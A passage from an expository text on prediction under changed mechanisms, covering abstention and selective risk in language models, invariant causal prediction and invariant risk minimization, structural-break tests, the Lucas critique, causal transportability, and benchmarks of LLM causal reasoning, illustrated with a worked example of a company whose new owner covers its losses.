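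Goldwasser and colleagues assume that a single function gives the correct label for every input, both during and after training. They say this usually holds for detecting illegal images, but note that a change in the law could change the function, and they do not address such changes.

For the taken-over company, the assumption holds if the input includes ownership, because one function can cover both kinds of company. Rejectron can then find a rival classifier that differs from the first only when an owner covers the losses, and abstain on those companies. This works only if the classifiers it can choose from include that rival and the new data contain enough such companies. If ownership is not recorded, the same input can have one correct label in training and another afterwards, so the guarantee no longer applies.

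*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies a learner that accepts or rejects a whole set of new cases. The learner's error must be small on any set it accepts, and it must accept with high probability when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. One of their algorithms compares the averages, variances and higher moments of the two sets of inputs and rejects the new set if these statistics differ too much. They assume nothing about the new inputs, but the training inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve.

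In the basic version, the labels again come from the same function before and after the shift. A more general version lets the labels differ and measures how much by

λ = the smallest possible sum of training error and test error for any one classifier of the permitted kind.

The guaranteed error then grows in proportion to λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Suppose generous owners take over every company in the new data. The recorded inputs keep the same distribution, but every correct label flips between "will spend less than 100 million" and "will spend more". Any classifier's error rates on the old and new data then add up to 1, so λ = 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the error. The learner still has to accept the new data, because the distribution of the inputs has not changed.

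Later papers expand what can be computed but don't remove this limit. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert an efficient algorithm for judging whole sets into one that judges single cases, if the original works for every distribution of training inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster PQ learning algorithms for several kinds of classifier, but their error bound still grows as the labels drift apart.

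*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to sequences of actions. The learner imitates an expert and stops as soon as another policy that fits the expert's demonstrations would act differently. This allows for some changes of mechanism. In one example, a car that learned on dry roads meets ice, where the same steering has different effects. The main results assume that the expert would act the same way in the same situation in both environments. The paper also covers experts whose behavior differs between environments, but the guarantees weaken as the difference grows.

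### Language models and facts they do not know

Recent experiments with language models mostly test whether a model abstains when it would get a fact wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, a threshold τ and scored a correct answer as 1 − τ, a wrong one as −τ and an abstention as 0. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − τ, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right is above τ.

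For one method, a confidence filter, the researchers asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and used 500 calibration questions to convert its relative preference for "True" over "False" into a probability. They compared this with a *selector*, a separate version of the model trained on 8,000 proposed answers to predict which were correct. On 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Nearly all of the additional answers came at the higher threshold, where the filter let through only two. At the lower threshold, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but 16% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the filter's.

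Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to answer or abstain, with rewards that penalized wrong answers. They tried three changes to the training recipe, but none gave a consistent improvement across three runs. This may be because the training compares several responses to the same question. If the model answers every time, a higher τ lowers all the rewards equally, so the comparison stays the same. The selector took far less computing time, but it was also trained on different data, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning cannot teach abstention.

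The selector did worse on questions from another collection, NQ-Open, when the researchers kept the calibration from the trivia questions. It got 57% of its answers right, although the thresholds required more than 65% and 85%, and it scored below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. Part of the shortfall came from automatic grading that rejected some valid answers. Correcting a sample of the grades brought the score close to zero, but not above it.

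Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked what models gain from training to abstain. They argue that a comparison is fair only at equal coverage, since any model can reduce its errors by answering less. At equal coverage, a method can leave fewer wrong answers by improving the answers themselves or by choosing better which ones to withhold:

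wrong answers left = wrong answers at the start − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. Of the 70 answers it still gives, 16 are wrong, a risk of 23%. If training also corrects a net 7 of those 70 answers, the risk falls to 13%, even though the model is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

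Zhang and colleagues measured both effects for TruthRL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train models to abstain. About 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. But filtering the original model's answers worked just as well, using a check that sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings varied. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. The researchers therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a separate confidence check based on the model's internal activity. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, this gave an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than two other methods of abstention training. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from one model, and on the other two the average risk was slightly higher than TruthRL's. A developer can also adjust the check's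 threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

The most capable models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it does not answer correctly. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks first on the test overall, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October, so these rates are not comparable with earlier ones.

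The guessing rate is the share of questions a model guesses wrongly on, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. It differs from selective risk, which is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 6 and abstains on 4 has a guessing rate of 60% (6 of 10) but a selective risk of about 6% (6 of 96). A model that answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on 6 and abstains on 54 has a lower guessing rate, 10% (6 of 60), but a higher selective risk, about 13% (6 of 46). A model that always abstains has a guessing rate of zero.

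All these experiments concern unknown facts rather than changed mechanisms. A model that never guesses at facts it doesn't know might still forecast 90 million for the company with the generous owner, because it would have the revenue, the spending rule and the news of the takeover, and no missing fact would make it hesitate.

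## Finding relations that hold across different settings

Training data often come from several *environments*, such as different years, countries or hospitals, and some mechanisms may differ between them. Similarity checks and confidence scores usually pool these data. A rule that holds in one environment and fails in another must depend on something that differs between the two. Keeping the environments separate can therefore reveal some of a rule's preconditions before the model is applied to a new case.

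### Why causal relations are stable

The takeover changed one mechanism and left the others alone. Economists have called this independence of mechanisms *autonomy* since the 1940s. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, built a statistical method on it. The relation between a variable and all its direct causes stays the same under any change to the system that leaves the variable's own mechanism alone.

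Other relations are less dependable, even when they predict better. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example that we can restate in terms of companies. Suppose we want to estimate a company's spending from its revenue and from a newspaper's guess at that spending. In convenient units, and counting from the average,

spending = revenue + U

newspaper's guess = spending + V.

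Revenue and U both have variance σ², and V has variance 1. In one environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. The best weights are then:

| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 1 | 1 |
| Guess only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | revenue 0.091, guess 0.909 | revenue 0.048, guess 0.952 |

Only the weight in the first row is the same in both environments, because revenue is a cause of spending and the newspaper's guess is an effect of it. Ordinary training would still use both inputs, because doing so reduces the average squared error in the first environment from 10 to about 0.9. But if the newspaper starts inventing its numbers, the rule that uses both inputs fails, while the rule that uses only revenue works as well as before.

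### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues' method, *invariant causal prediction*, searches for direct causes by looking for relations that don't change. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of possible predictors.
2. Test whether the target has the same relation to them in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors. Reject the set if the difference is significant at some level α, such as 5%.
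3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one.
4. Select the variables that appear in all the sets that passed.

The guarantee is that

probability that every selected variable is a direct cause ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the search includes the full set of direct causes, which a valid test wrongly rejects with probability at most α. If that set passes, the intersection in step 4 can contain only direct causes.

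The researchers illustrate the test with gene-activity data, some of it from experiments that disabled other genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in those experiments than in the ordinary data, so the empty set failed. Once they accounted for a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so that set passed. The method would then select either YPL273W or nothing, depending on whether any set without it also passes.

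The guarantee requires that the environments do not change how the target is produced and that no hidden variable affects the relation. Analysts may also create environments by splitting one data set, but not by a variable that the target affects. If the target affects spending, for instance, they could split companies by founding year but not by spending. The number of possible sets of predictors is a practical limit, since 20 predictors give more than a million sets.

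### How ownership enters the accepted set

Suppose we have data from two countries and call a company "backed" if its owner covers its losses. In country A, 10% of companies are backed and the average revenue is 100 million. In country B, 40% are backed and the average revenue is 200 million. In both countries, self-funding companies spend 0.9 times their revenue, and backed companies spend 400 million on average, whatever their revenue. The test then compares these averages, in millions:

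| Predictors | Companies compared | Country A | Country B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 121 | 268 | No |
| Revenue | Revenue of 100 | 121 | 214 | No |
| Ownership | Self-funding | 90 | 180 | No |
| Revenue and ownership | Self-funding, revenue of 100 | 90 | 90 | Yes |
| | Backed, revenue of 100 | 400 | 400 | |

Only revenue and ownership together pass, so the method selects both. (The test must allow the coefficient of revenue to depend on ownership, because backing replaces the formula instead of adding a fixed amount.)

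If neither country had any backed companies, revenue alone would pass and ownership would drop out of the intersection. The guarantee would still hold, since revenue is a cause of spending. But it covers only the variables that the method selects, which may not include every cause, so a forecaster who relied on them would still be wrong about the first takeover.

Ownership would also drop out if 10% of companies in each country were backed. Companies with revenue of 100 million would then spend 121 million on average in each country, so revenue alone would pass the test. An ordinary regression would do better here because it can use the difference between backed and self-funding companies within a country.

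If the shares differ but nobody recorded ownership, every set fails. This means that at least one assumption is wrong and that something outside the data may be affecting spending, but the failure doesn't identify what that is.

### Invariant risk minimization

Testing sets of variables makes little sense for photographs, where no single pixel is a cause of what we want to predict. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a network trained to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most cows stand on pasture and most camels in desert, so the network learns to judge by the background and fails on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, which is a reason to distrust it.

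Their method, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), looks for features of the input that have the same relation to the answer everywhere. Let Φ turn an input into features, let w turn the features into a prediction, and let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e. The objective is to

minimize the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over all training environments,

subject to: in every environment e, no other w would give a lower error with the same Φ.

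This is very hard to solve directly, because checking the condition requires a separate optimization in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimize the sum over e of [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here w is a number that multiplies every prediction. If making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the rule incurs a penalty. λ determines how much the penalty counts.

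In the newspaper example, a rule that uses only the guess has no penalty at a weight of 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second, so no single nonzero weight has no penalty in both. Among all weighted sums of revenue and the guess, only two have no penalty in either environment. One gives revenue a weight of 1 and ignores the guess, and the other always predicts the average. The first has the lower error, so with a large enough λ, training settles close to it.

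Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9), but they flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model that relied on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then colored the digits red or green. Color matched the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A model given the images without color scored 73.0% in the test, so IRMv1 had removed most of the reliance on color.

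### What critics found

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many environments IRM needs. They divide the features behind the data into invariant ones, such as an animal's shape, and environmental ones, such as the background, whose link to the answer varies between environments. If the data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant rule when there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer, its solution relies on environmental features. A rule that uses only environmental features can even have a lower training error than the best invariant rule. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, but few data sets come from thousands of environments.

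Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear data, a rule can satisfy IRM's objective almost perfectly and look almost identical to the best invariant rule during training, but behave like a rule learned by ordinary training in a sufficiently different environment. If the relation between the environmental features and the answer is reversed there, the rule is wrong nearly every time. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also requires many environments and covers only the linear case, though they point out that two environments were enough in their experiment with digits.

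The simplification in the practical version causes another problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two inputs and the answer are each +1 or −1. The first input matches the answer 90% of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. The test loss is 0.18 with the full IRM objective, 0.28 with ordinary training, which makes no attempt at invariance, and 0.38 with the linear restriction behind IRMv1. The three resulting rules favor the same answers and differ only in how confident they are. That difference would still matter to a system that uses confidence to decide when to abstain.

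Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, published the broadest practical comparison as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven collections of images, testing each network on an environment left out of its training. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method.

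On the colored digits, the result depended on how hyperparameters such as λ were chosen. When they were chosen using only data from the training environments, IRM and ordinary training both scored about 52%, averaged over the held-out environments. When they were chosen using data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM's advantage therefore appeared only with data that a forecaster wouldn't have in a new environment.

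The comparison provides less evidence about changed mechanisms than its size suggests, because only the colored digits have a relation between input and answer that changes by design. In the other six collections, the environments differ mainly in how the pictures look. For example, a dog may appear in a photograph or a cartoon, but the correct label is the same.

Recent writing has not settled the matter. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the value of these methods depends on whether the chosen environments are enough to identify the invariant rule, and tuning and data coverage can matter as much as the choice of method. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, still defends the principle and extends it to language models. He argues that a frequently repeated falsehood is probable under such a model, so a better test of a statement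 is whether it survives relevant changes of setting. Applying this test still requires someone to decide which changes are relevant.

### Testing for a break

Invariance can also serve as an alarm: if a relation that used to be stable now looks different, its precondition may have failed. The standard test comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. (He is not the Chow whose rule says when a model should abstain.) The test compares one line fitted to all the data with separate lines for the old and new settings. Separate lines always fit at least as well, so the question is whether they fit better than chance would explain. The test statistic is

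F = [(RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2k)],

where RSS is the sum of squared errors for the single line, RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums for the separate lines, k is the number of parameters in each line, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases.

Suppose we have 20 companies from each setting and a line with two parameters, a slope and an intercept. The single line has a squared-error sum of 150, and the separate lines have 40 and 50. Then

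F = [(150 − 90) / 2] / [90 / 36] = 30 / 2.5 = 12.

If the relation had not changed, F would exceed about 3.3 only 5% of the time, so the relation probably changed. The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in both settings.

A variant works even with a single new case, and Peters and colleagues use it in one version of their method. It compares the error on the new case with the errors that are normal for the old line. Take the rule learned from 20 self-funding companies, and suppose it typically misses by 10%, or about 0.1 in logarithms. The company with the generous owner had a leverage of 0.06. It spent 400 million instead of 90 million, an error of 1.49 in logarithms, so

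F = 1.49² / (0.1² × 1.06) ≈ 210,

far above the 5% cutoff of about 4.4. For so large a change, one outcome is plenty.

Smaller changes take longer to show, and Chow's test also requires the analyst to say where the break might be. *Sequential tests* avoid this by updating a running total after every case. In the *cumulative sum* method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, the total is

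new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 0.5),

where z is the latest error divided by the typical error. A common choice is to raise an alarm when the total passes 5. If companies begin to overspend their forecasts by one typical error on average, the alarm comes after about 10 cases. If nothing has changed, a false alarm comes about once in 900 cases. A lower threshold would catch changes sooner but cause more false exceptions.

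All these tests need outcomes from the new setting. Nobody can calculate the forecast's error for the company that was taken over until it has spent its 400 million, which is too late to prevent the harm. A bank that lends to hundreds of such companies could still benefit, because errors in the forecasts for the first few would show that its forecasts for the rest may also be wrong.

### When acting on a rule breaks it

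Waiting for outcomes is especially harmful when the decision itself changes the relation. Suppose a government considers promising to cover all companies' losses. Its economists find in past data that companies spend 0.9 times their revenue, so there are hardly any losses and the promise seems almost free. But managers kept spending below revenue because nobody would rescue them. Once the government makes the promise, they have much less reason to limit their spending.

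The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in general in 1976, and economists call it the *Lucas critique*. People's behavior depends on what they expect the government to do, so relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The best-known example is the link between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that governments could lower unemployment by raising inflation. But once people expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the drop in unemployment fades.

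Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things that a policy would not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This is again a search for invariant relations, but it relies on theory to say what will stay the same. The government in the example has no data from a country with such a promise, so it has to reason from what it knows about managers' incentives. (A causal diagram can make this kind of reasoning explicit.)

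### Exceptions that never appear in the data

Even a large and varied data set may not include a rare exception. If an exception occurs independently in a share r of cases, the probability that a random sample of N cases contains none is

(1 − r)^N.

If one company in 1,000 is backed, a sample of 1,000 companies has a 37% chance of including none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For a 95% chance of including at least one, we need about 3,000 companies, or 3/r, where r is the fraction of companies that are backed. If the sample includes none, a model can get the exception right only by using knowledge from outside the sample.

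Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied this problem with language models that write programs. The model receives the written rules of a board game and sample games played with random moves, and writes a program that simulates the game. If the program matches the real game on every sampled move, a search algorithm uses it to choose moves.

The game was a small chess variant with an added tiebreak that gave the win to the player with more pieces if neither side had won after 100 moves. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of random games, so 36% of the time a sample of 40 games included none that it decided. But it decided about half of the games between competent players. A program without the tiebreak could therefore pass the check perfectly and still play badly. In 2,400 games against an opponent with the full rules, a hand-written program of this kind scored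 40.4%, counting draws as half, while two players with the full rules scored about even.

One remedy is to look for exceptions deliberately instead of sampling at random. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, 2,000 random games failed to expose an error in a program, but replacing one of them with a game played by a competent player exposed it. Someone checking the spending rule could likewise look for companies with unusual owners.

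Examples of an exception may not be enough for a model to learn it. Aguilar Martín gave two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the written rules without the tiebreak, along with 200 random games, and drew new games each time the model revised its program. There was only a 0.6% chance that the first 200 games included no tiebreak. Each model wrote 20 programs, and none of the 40 included the tiebreak.

This result was weaker than it looked, because the feedback had cut off the correct outcomes and left the models with hardly any usable evidence. Aguilar Martín fixed the feedback so that it showed the correct outcome beside the program's own, and ran the test 12 more times. All 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak. In nine of them, the model had fixed everything else, and those programs were right on about 99.9% of moves.

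The experiment covers one rule and models from March 2026, so newer models may do better. The written rules also described a version of the game with draws instead of a tiebreak, and the models may have followed the text over the examples. When the text included the tiebreak, the models programmed it correctly on the first attempt.

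## Using a causal diagram to decide whether a rule carries over

A causal diagram can record knowledge from outside the data precisely enough to use in calculations. An analyst marks the mechanisms that may differ in the new setting, and can then work out whether a known effect carries over and how to adjust it.

### Marking what may differ

Researchers sometimes measure a causal effect by experiment in one population, the source, and want to know the effect in another, the target, where they can only observe. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this problem *transportability*. To analyze it, they draw a *selection diagram*, which is the causal diagram that both populations share plus a marker, S, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between them.

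Take the two countries from before, where 10% of companies in A and 40% in B are backed, meaning that an owner covers their losses. If the countries differ only in who owns companies, the selection diagram is

S → ownership → spending ← revenue.

The important assumption is that no arrow runs from S to spending. It implies that companies with the same revenue and the same kind of owner spend alike in both countries. An analyst who had no reason to leave out any arrow would have to draw one from S to every variable, and then nothing measured in A would help with B.

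Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers like to list threats to generalizing a result but rarely state the assumptions that would justify generalizing it, because explicit assumptions attract criticism. A selection diagram makes those assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them.

### The transport formula

Let x be revenue, y spending and z ownership, and let a star mark probabilities in country B. We want P\*(y | do(x)), the distribution of spending in B if somebody set revenue to x. The derivation has three steps:

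1. Split the companies by ownership: P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P\*(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | do(x)), summing over the values of z.
2. S affects spending only through ownership. Among companies with the same ownership, the country therefore makes no difference, and P\*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z).
3. Revenue does not affect ownership, so P\*(z | do(x)) = P\*(z).

Together these give the simplest *transport formula*:

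P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

The effects come from the experiment in A, and the weights come from counting backed companies in B. Step 3 would fail if low revenue attracted rescuers, because ownership would then depend on revenue.

As before, an extra 10 million of revenue raises spending by 9 million in self-funding companies and by nothing in backed ones. The average effects are then

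country A: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 million

country B: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4 million.

Applying A's average to B without adjusting it would overstate the effect by half. If we know who owns a particular company, we don't need an average. The effect is either 9 million or zero, so 5.4 million would be wrong for every company in B.

Reweighting can be wrong even when the populations visibly differ. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where the average age is higher. If age changes how people respond to the treatment, the doctors should reweight by age. In another version, the records contain language skills instead of age. These skills depend on age but don't affect the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn the skills earlier, the effect carries over unchanged, and reweighting by skill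 would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the effect may need adjusting. The records could look identical in both cases, so the analyst has to know which mechanism differs.

### When no formula exists

For larger diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a procedure that always returns an answer. It splits the effect into pieces and checks whether each piece either carries over directly from the source experiment or follows from observations in the target. If every piece passes, it combines them into a formula. Otherwise, it returns the part of the diagram that causes the failure. They prove that the procedure finds a formula whenever one exists.

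A formula can still be useless if the source data are too narrow. Suppose that country A has no backed companies. The diagram and the formula stay the same, but nobody has measured the effect for backed companies, so the average in B is

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (unknown effect).

If a backed company might spend anything from none to all of an extra 10 million, the average lies between 5.4 and 9.4 million. To narrow that range, the analyst needs data on backed companies from elsewhere, or an argument about why an owner's guarantee makes revenue irrelevant.

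The rule fails in a different way if the mechanism that determines spending is not the same in A and B, perhaps because B has an unrecorded tax rule. S then points directly to spending, and effects measured in A no longer apply even to companies with the same kind of owner. The analyst may still be able to estimate the effect from B's own records, provided no hidden factor influences both revenue and spending. If one does, no formula for the effect exists.

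Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with two artificial models, which we can restate in terms of companies. In both, demand is strong or weak with equal probability, nobody records it, and revenue is high exactly when demand is strong. In country A, a company expands only if its revenue and demand do not match. In country B, it expands only if they match according to model 1, and always according to model 2. The share of companies that expand is then:

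| | A, observed | A, revenue set high | B, observed | B, revenue set high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The two models give the same values for everything the analyst can measure but different values for the effect in B, so no calculation from those measurements can be right for both. More data of the same kind would not help, but an experiment in B would.

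### What robust performance implies

Most machine-learning models learn from data and never receive a causal diagram. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any model able to adapt to enough kinds of change must nevertheless have some causal knowledge.

An agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. A *local intervention* changes a variable without reference to the others, such as fixing a company's ownership or adding 10 million to its revenue. A mixture applies several of these interventions with chosen probabilities. The theorem is that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The errors in the reconstructed probabilities shrink to zero with δ, roughly in proportion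 when δ is small. With zero regret, the observer can recover the exact diagram and probabilities for everything that influences the agent's utility.

The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster earns a point for correctly predicting whether a company will spend more than its revenue, and an observer knows that 10% of self-funding companies do. The observer varies the share of backed companies, telling the forecaster each time, and the forecaster switches from "no" to "yes" when the share reaches 50%. At that point both answers must be equally good, so half of all companies overspend. If b is the share of backed companies that overspend,

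0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × b = 0.5,

which gives b = 0.9. The forecaster never stated this number, but its decisions depend on it.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not influence the environment variables that determine its utility. A forecast usually meets this condition, but an order to cut spending does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to such decisions, but they have not proved it.
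- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The agent must do well after changes to any of the environment's variables, including ones it cannot observe. It may know what changed, which makes its task easier.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much an outcome varies but never its average.

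None of this shows that a particular language model has a causal model of company finance. A chatbot that answers ordinary budget questions well may never have faced a change of ownership, and the theorem applies only to agents that handle all such changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less. An agent has "learned" a causal model, in their sense, if its decisions contain the same information as one. It need not store a diagram, reason with one or be able to describe one. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data do not determine the causal relations, no agent can learn them from those data.

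### Who supplies the diagram

Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the analyst knows, at least roughly, where two populations may differ, and they concede that this takes more knowledge than drawing a diagram for one population. Bareinboim and Pearl mention that algorithms can help to infer a diagram from data, but as the language skills example shows, the same data can fit diagrams that call for different adjustments. In the example of the company that was taken over, someone still has to identify ownership as a possible difference.

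A language model may know enough about companies to draw the causal diagram itself. It could also draw the diagram from a news report about the takeover, but then it has to use the causal relations the report describes, even when they differ from the ones it would normally expect.

### Stories that contradict common knowledge

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested this with short stories in which each event causes the next. In one, a woman's stressful job makes her lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually happy, and her happiness sharpens her thinking. A model asked whether the job led to her happiness should answer yes based on the story, although common knowledge suggests no.

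For a more realistic test, the researchers took chains of causes from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web. They asked the model which links it found atypical, then compared 100 stories containing such links with 100 that had none. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. It answered directly, reasoned step by step, or first wrote out the causal diagram, from which the researchers read off the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

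| Story | Direct | Step by step | From the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the web, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Sentences from the web, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Sentences written by a model, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Sentences written by a model, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |

With sentences from the web, the model's direct answers to the conflicting questions were barely better than chance, but it could extract a mostly correct diagram. These stories mentioned causes before effects, so a model could have produced the right diagram just by listing events in order. Event order cannot fully explain the result, though, because extraction worked equally well in a separate experiment with stories told in reverse. But in that experiment, the diagram's benefit disappeared when the model received the story again along with the diagram.

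Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on single premises instead of stories, and included a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking. When a premise repeated something the models had already learned, they answered correctly at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to 60–75%. When it contradicted what they had learned, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but helped only a little with contradictions.

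Some of these questions are harder to interpret than the stories. In one, the premise is that excessive rain expands deserts, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. A model might answer "no" because it ignored the premise, or because cacti might not thrive in so much rain. The models are also more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) later tested whether a model uses a causal diagram once it has one. Researchers gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B a diagram and a hypothesis to judge, then swapped the diagram for one that implied the opposite answer. The model changed its answer to match in 90.1% of 192 cases, but in only 28.1% when it also saw the original text. The model had reason to trust the text, which contradicted the swapped diagram, so this drop is not necessarily a mistake. Rereading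 the text did not harm Qwen3.5-27B as it had harmed GPT-4o. When Qwen3.5-27B worked from its own diagram, its accuracy was 93.0% with the text and 89.1% without it, a difference of five problems out of 128.

### High scores that do not depend on the diagram

Language models do much better on CLadder, a popular test that generates yes-or-no questions from Pearl's theory, and recent models regularly score above 90%. But *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points when the questions left out the background and the description of the causal diagram, which formal causal reasoning needs to determine the answer.

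The likely reason is that the questions follow patterns. Many give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, because the test seldom includes a diagram that would reverse it. A random forest, a simple statistical model, scored 87% using superficial features of the text. Clarke and colleagues suspect that language models learned these patterns from copies of the test in their training data, but they cannot check this. Models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions.

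Familiar words also help. *Caliper* (2026) found that familiar variable names raised five models' scores on CLadder's intervention questions by an average of 7.6 points when the stories fitted common sense, but by about zero when the stories used nonsense words. The three models that still gave varied answers to the nonsense stories scored near chance.

People rely on familiar content too. According to *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people were twice as likely to think a table got wet after someone knocked over an empty teapot as after they knocked over an empty jar, and language models showed the same tendency. People also often inferred that a glass of water would spill when someone bumped into a lamp instead of the table holding the glass.

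### Carrying over published findings

The closest test to the two-country problem uses real economic research. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models a finding from one study, such as that higher subsidies increased insurance take-up in a Chinese province. They then asked the models to predict whether a similar study in another setting found a positive, negative, mixed or statistically insignificant effect. The models were right 75% of the time on average. Always copying the first study's result would have been right 70% of the time, because the two results matched in 291 of the 415 pairs.

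To measure the influence of the first study, the researchers also asked about the second setting alone, or with an unrelated finding. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions:

| | No finding given | Unrelated finding | Related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies agree (291) | 83.3 | 79.4 | 87.7 |
| Studies differ (124) | 55.8 | 51.8 | 44.3 |

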